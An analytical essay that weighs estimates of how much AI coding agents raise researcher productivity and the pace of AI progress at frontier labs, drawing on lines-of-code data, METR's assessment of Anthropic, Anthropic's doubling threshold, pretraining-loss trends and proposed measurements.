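AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, more than writing high-stakes code, such as code that runs an expensive training job. In the second model, Kwa separates the two and assumes that high-stakes code gets a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If low-stakes code becomes 8 times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes 8^(1/3) = 2 times as fast to write. Kwa also treats the two kinds of code as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

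If a researcher split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI, low-stakes output has to rise about 12-fold and high-stakes output about 4-fold to match an eightfold rise in total lines. The value of the code then rises about 6.2-fold instead of eightfold, and researcher uplift is √6.2, or 2.49. If low-stakes code took anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

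Wordier code could lower the estimate further. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI as when they could not (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Tasks in that trial also took 19% longer with AI, so by these figures lines per hour would have risen by roughly half (1.83/1.19 ≈ 1.54) even though the work slowed down.

Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4-fold. Kwa's model of low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. The 1.83 comes from a small number of developers using old models, so it may not describe Anthropic's code today. Kwa argues that wordiness is unlikely to explain more than about a doubling. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and newer models don't seem much wordier than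 the ones staff used then. Wordiness therefore poorly explains the later rise from 2.5 to 8, though Kwa concedes that code could also bloat once researchers no longer have time to read it.

A second problem is code that works but contributes little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Anthropic reports a similar case from April, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but probably not worth four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have started on them earlier.

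Low-value code written by agents is still worth something. Someone who spends an hour directing an agent to do low-value coding that would take 25 hours by hand gives up an hour of more important work. If that was a sensible choice, each of the 25 hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of important work. Kwa doubts that most people's speedup on such tasks exceeds 25 times, so 4% is a rough lower limit.

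The model depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, which they may not do. Suppose coding becomes 5 times as fast, and a researcher enjoys working with agents so much that they increase their coding time from 50% to 80% of the week. They produce 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code, but only 0.4 times as much other work. In the neutral case their uplift is √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79, which is less than the √5, or 2.24, they would have got by keeping the old split. Someone who saw only the eightfold rise in code would estimate √8, or 2.83.

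### The share of time spent coding

Kwa chose 50% as the share of time spent coding because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. The result depends far more on this guess than on the elasticity. At 30%, the simple formula gives an uplift of 8^0.3, or 1.87, and the uplift passes 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time. Microsoft reported that its own developers spent 25–30% of the day coding, including testing and debugging. AI researchers may well code more than that, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure.

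The simple formula gives these uplifts when the lower coding share is combined with discounts for wordy and useless code:

| Rise in useful code | Coding was 30% of the time | Coding was 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| 4.4 times (code is 1.83 times as wordy) | 1.56 | 2.09 |
| 2.7 times (code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is worthless) | 1.34 | 1.63 |

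The last row is close to an objection from Nate Rush, also at METR. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 times and the argument for an uplift above 2 fails. Rush is also less sure who the eightfold figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past year as a contributor, and much of its code goes into products rather than research. If product teams account for most of the rise, researchers have gained less.

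The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help with judgment. For 129 moments when a researcher had led a session astray, it asked Mythos Preview what to do next. Another Claude model, acting as the judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But for 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

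For the answers in Anthropic's poll to be right, AI would have to help researchers a great deal with work other than coding. In the quarter of the poll, code output was 5.8 times its earlier level, which gives an uplift of √5.8, or 2.4, from coding alone. To reach the poll's figure of 4, researchers would also have had to become about 2.8 times as productive at everything else.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, with the true value probably above 2. That is reasonable if coding took half of researchers' time. Because that share is uncertain, 1.5 to 2.5 seems a fairer range for the effect of coding agents alone, and the published data can't narrow it much.

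### Whether ordinary software development contradicts the model

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to estimate the elasticity. If coding and other work were strict complements, a researcher who spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, however fast the agents were. At an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds a speedup above 23 times and a coding share below 17% implausible, and so estimates that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

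Demirer and colleagues used GitHub repositories to estimate how far more code can make up for a lack of review and other effort on the way to a release, and got a value of about 0.25. In Kwa's model, that value would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and take up only 1.5% of researchers' time. The two estimates need not conflict, because Kwa's concerns a whole job, in which a researcher can run an additional experiment instead of spending longer planning the first one. An experiment also needs no customers and often no release, so fewer steps can hold it up.

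Kwa's lower limit also depends on the eightfold figure being accurate. If useful code rose only 2.7-fold, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be only about 7 times as fast and to take up 18% of researchers' time. Both numbers pass Kwa's tests, and the uplift would be about 1.9. So the low estimate from GitHub could apply to AI researchers too, if most of their additional code isn't useful.

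The GitHub results cast more doubt on the step from code to research output. Developers who adopted agents alongside their own work wrote 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same rise as at Anthropic, but opened only 65% more pull requests and made only 20% more releases. Low starting points inflate these averages, so they aren't a fair test of Kwa's formula, but they show that an eightfold rise in lines can come with a small rise in finished work. Anthropic has run into similar limits. Human review has become a bottleneck, and staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

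### What the companies could measure

Anthropic and OpenAI already hold most of the data needed for a better estimate. The most useful data would show how researchers divided their time before agents and how they divide it now. The share of time they spent coding before agents would replace Kwa's guess of 50%, and the change in that share would help estimate the elasticity. If researchers spent half their time coding before agents and still do, the elasticity is probably near 1, while a fall to 17% would suggest 0.5. Calendars and activity logs would be better sources than memory.

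To measure wordiness, a company could take samples of its code from 2024 and 2026, have a model delete every line that isn't needed for the code to work, and compare how much remains. It could also ask engineers which of last month's changes they would have made without AI. To answer most of Rush's questions about the population, it could report separate figures for research and product code, for the median and average contributor, and for people who have been there since 2024.

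Better surveys would help measure the parts of researchers' work that produce no code. METR describes its survey of 349 technical workers as larger and more detailed than those Anthropic has used. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample, and would like an outside group to run the same survey at every company. Well-informed employees would probably misunderstand the definition less often, but people with a strong interest in forecasting AI may also have firm opinions about the answer.

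Anthropic tracks more direct measures of how AI is accelerating its research, but it removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report because it considered them too sensitive. In September, Anthropic said these measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI. It did see early signs of possible acceleration, and it warned that the measures lag behind events. Progress also depends on computing power, so researcher uplift could still be above 2.

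AI companies could also run a randomized trial that outsiders cannot. When a new model is ready for internal use, a company could give it to research teams on random dates over several weeks and compare how many planned experiments each team completes. Having to work without AI drove developers away from METR's trial, but this trial would not require that. The result would cover only the effect of moving from one model to the next, but a company that repeated the trial with each new model could track how those effects accumulate.

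## Estimating whether AI progress itself speeds up

Coding tools may speed up AI research much less than they speed up coding, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas for training a model more efficiently. Writing the code to test them used to take five days, and an agent cuts that to half a day. Each test uses all of the team's chips for two days, so the tests have to run one after another and take 20 days in total. The project now takes 20.5 days instead of 25, which makes it 1.22 times as fast even though the coding is ten times as fast.

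The *R&D speedup*, the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, is therefore usually smaller than researcher uplift. The gap could narrow if researchers used the saved time to design smaller tests or drop the least promising ideas.

### A rule for labor and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, suggested a rough rule:

pace of progress = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

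Both inputs are multiples of their earlier levels. Doubling both doubles the pace, while doubling labor alone raises it by 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. Kwa used the rule to convert researcher uplift into an R&D speedup, with computing power held constant so that its growth doesn't count as AI's contribution:

| Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.66 times |
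| 2.83 times (Kwa's simplest estimate, from lines of code) | 1.77 times |
| 3.52 times | 2 times |
| 4 times (the median answer in Anthropic's poll) | 2.14 times |

The rule assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 1, the neutral case. If the two are complements, the same uplift achieves less. Putting Greenblatt's weights into the CES formula gives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Speedup from unlimited uplift |
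|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.55 times | 2.22 times |
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 1.30 times |
| Near 0 | None | None |

If the elasticity is below about 0.46, AI could never double the pace of progress by helping researchers, no matter how good it became, unless the researchers also got more chips.

Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under the rule multiplies total research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, research input would be 5.1 times as high, although AI's own contribution would have only just doubled it. The pace of progress may rise by less than that if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

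### Anthropic's doubling threshold

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the Anthropic safety policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a warning threshold with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

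In April, the company said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgment. It has not published the method behind this claim. Kwa notes that an uplift of 2.83 is consistent with the claim, since the rule converts 2.83 to 1.77. The poll's answer of 4 is too high to be consistent with it, unless the 4 describes a parallel gain, like having four times as many staff.

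Anthropic's later statements came closer to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times from two other Anthropic system cards. In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

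Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Whether the company has crossed it depends partly on how it rounds its estimate, because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

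### METR's estimate from inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct public estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

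METR relied in part on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This difference may be because the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

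A single large improvement can also look like a faster pace. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a company releases a bigger type of model that adds 10 points once. Scores rise by 25 points that year, 1.67 times the usual amount, but by 15 again the next year. In a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph with a jump when Mythos arrived, and found that the data fitted well with a smaller change in pace afterward, to 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no lasting change in pace.

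METR had better evidence than this index, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment that the pace has about doubled. METR itself wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

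### How long a task AI can finish

METR also tracks public models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

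This is rapid progress, but whether it is speeding up depends on how it is measured. A horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals gains more hours each time, but its doubling time stays constant. Researchers who measure progress in doublings would see an acceleration only if the doubling time became shorter.

The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. If choosing the right experiment depends on this kind of judgment, the time horizon overstates how quickly AI is taking over research.

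### Pretraining loss

The first stage of building a language model, *pretraining*, teaches it to predict text. Researchers measure the result on text that the model hasn't seen. At each step, they record the probability that the model gave to the *token* (a word or part of one) that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token).

This number, also called *pretraining loss*, falls as predictions improve. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed them as a basis for shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses mean the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40%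 and 47%, respectively.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models, all measured on one test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

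That does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Loss therefore misses most of the progress that OpenAI made during the slow period before 2026, which makes the later acceleration look larger than it was for AI as a whole.

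The same fall in loss can also represent different amounts of progress. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If that minimum were 0.6 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four fifths. Nobody knows the minimum. OpenAI's test set is also small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect the measured loss.

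### Why a faster trend doesn't identify its cause

A new idea has sped up AI progress before, without much help from coding agents. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The acceleration appeared mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that it may not apply to other kinds of work.

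OpenAI's falling loss may have an ordinary explanation too. In another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research at once. Suppose research could lower a company's loss by 0.05 a year, but the company can't use any of it for two years. Over the next eight months, it applies both the backlog and the new research from those months. Its loss falls by 0.10 + 0.033 = 0.133, a rate of 0.20 a year, which is four times the rate at which its research was advancing. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but the timing fits, since the break in METR's lines comes just before the model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research.

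Computing power, staff, new ideas and AI assistance have all changed at the same time. By Greenblatt's rule, each of these combinations doubles the pace of progress:

| Research staff | Computing power for research | Researcher uplift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 3.5 times |
| Unchanged | 4.7 times | None |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.33 times |

The table treats having 50% more staff as equivalent to everyone working 1.5 times as fast, which overstates the benefit of hiring. A company's benchmark scores would look the same in all three cases.

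Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. Bigger training runs therefore can't explain most of the recent gains. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can keep its final training runs the same size while using far more computing power for the experiments that precede them.

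Kaplan's account also doesn't include how fast algorithms used to improve, which we need to know to tell whether the pace has doubled. *Algorithmic progress* is usually measured by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the improvement is several times a year, perhaps ten or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. If the normal rate is threefold a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a ninefold improvement. But that same ninefold improvement would be slightly slower than normal if the usual rate is tenfold.

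### Dividing the credit between AI and computing power

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.72 times that level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Under Greenblatt's rule, reaching that pace with constant computing power would require a researcher uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

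Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more chips. If AI makes researchers 1.72 times as productive and the company increases its computing power for experiments by the same factor, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 1.72^0.55 × 1.72^0.45 = 1.72. The same acceleration then requires a much smaller productivity uplift than it would if computing power stayed fixed. In that case AI accounts for only 55% of this part of the acceleration, and its share of the total falls from 80% to 44%.

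*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments may still have grown faster, as Tadepalli's argument requires. The argument also assumes that more chips don't become steadily harder to get. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI would regain its 80% share if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Chips are scarce enough that AI's true share may be between 44% and 80%.

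The split affects estimates of how tightly computing power limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that progress roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster than before, so additional labor must have been enough to cause the doubling. Davidson takes this as evidence against economists who treat labor and computing power as strict complements. If Tadepalli is right, however, labor and computing power for experiments grew together, and the doubling is weak evidence of what labor can do alone. According to Barlark, one Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "no longer bottlenecked on code" but only on ideas and computing power.

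Davidson still considers it plausible that computing power will become a tighter limit later. Some improvements may also appear only in very large models, so researchers couldn't find them with small experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell thinks that even if a company had millions of automated researchers, having to divide up their work and recombine the results could cap progress.

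It is also debatable whether to credit AI for chips that a company bought because AI had made its researchers faster. Those chips are an indirect effect of AI, so forecasts of progress should include them. But a regulator deciding whether to restrict chips needs to separate their effect from AI's direct effect, and so does Anthropic, whose threshold excludes acceleration that comes from computing power.

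### Experiments that could separate the causes

The cleanest test would randomly withhold AI from some research teams and keep each team's chips the same. Randomly varying the number of chips as well would test Greenblatt's rule directly. If the rule is right, a team with twice as many chips should progress about 1.37 times (2^0.45) as fast, with or without AI.

Many researchers would refuse to work without AI, as developers did in METR's trial, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to slow down its own staff. It may also have too few teams to measure the effect. If output varies between teams with a standard deviation of half the average, detecting a 50% gain takes 16 teams in each group, and detecting a 20% gain takes 100. Giving some teams twice as many chips would mean taking chips from other projects or paying customers.

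Teams also share what they learn. Suppose the teams with AI discover a training method that doubles the progress of any team that uses it. If the teams without AI adopt it the next week, a comparison between the groups will then show no effect, even though AI has doubled the company's pace. Stopping the groups from sharing discoveries would solve this, but the company would lose much of the benefit.

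### Records of experiments and ideas

Companies could instead record every experiment, including who proposed it, how much computing power it used, and whether the idea went into the next model. Suppose a lab tested 40 ideas last year and adopted 10, and this year it tested 160 and adopted 20. Adopted ideas doubled, even though experiments quadrupled. If computing power also doubled, that would account for a factor of 1.37 under Greenblatt's rule, and the remaining factor of 1.46 would come from staff, AI and luck. The lab could then remove the effect of hiring.

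Ideas differ too much in value for a simple count, so the lab would also have to measure how much each one improves training. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) made a similar measurement for public methods by training small models with different combinations of model designs and training data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement worked mostly independently, which makes it easier to value each one.

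Labs can afford such tests only with small models, and the results may not hold for large ones. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less in large models, and that better designs may help mainly by making large models possible to train. A lab that valued its ideas this way could reward the wrong ones. It would also struggle to decide whether a researcher or an agent had an idea that emerged from a long exchange between them. Outsiders would probably never see the records, because they contain the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

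### Surveys that stay the same

Repeated surveys inside companies would be the cheapest option. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's survey of 16 employees had poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automates it. A survey would miss this acceleration if it covered only whether AI can replace a researcher.

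A better survey would ask the same people every quarter how much their output would fall without AI, and separately how much it would fall with half the chips. Answers to the second question would show whether computing power was becoming a tighter limit. But people would be guessing about conditions they no longer experience, and newer hires are less likely to have done research without AI. If the answers help decide whether a company has crossed a safety threshold, employees who know this may bias their answers toward the result they want.
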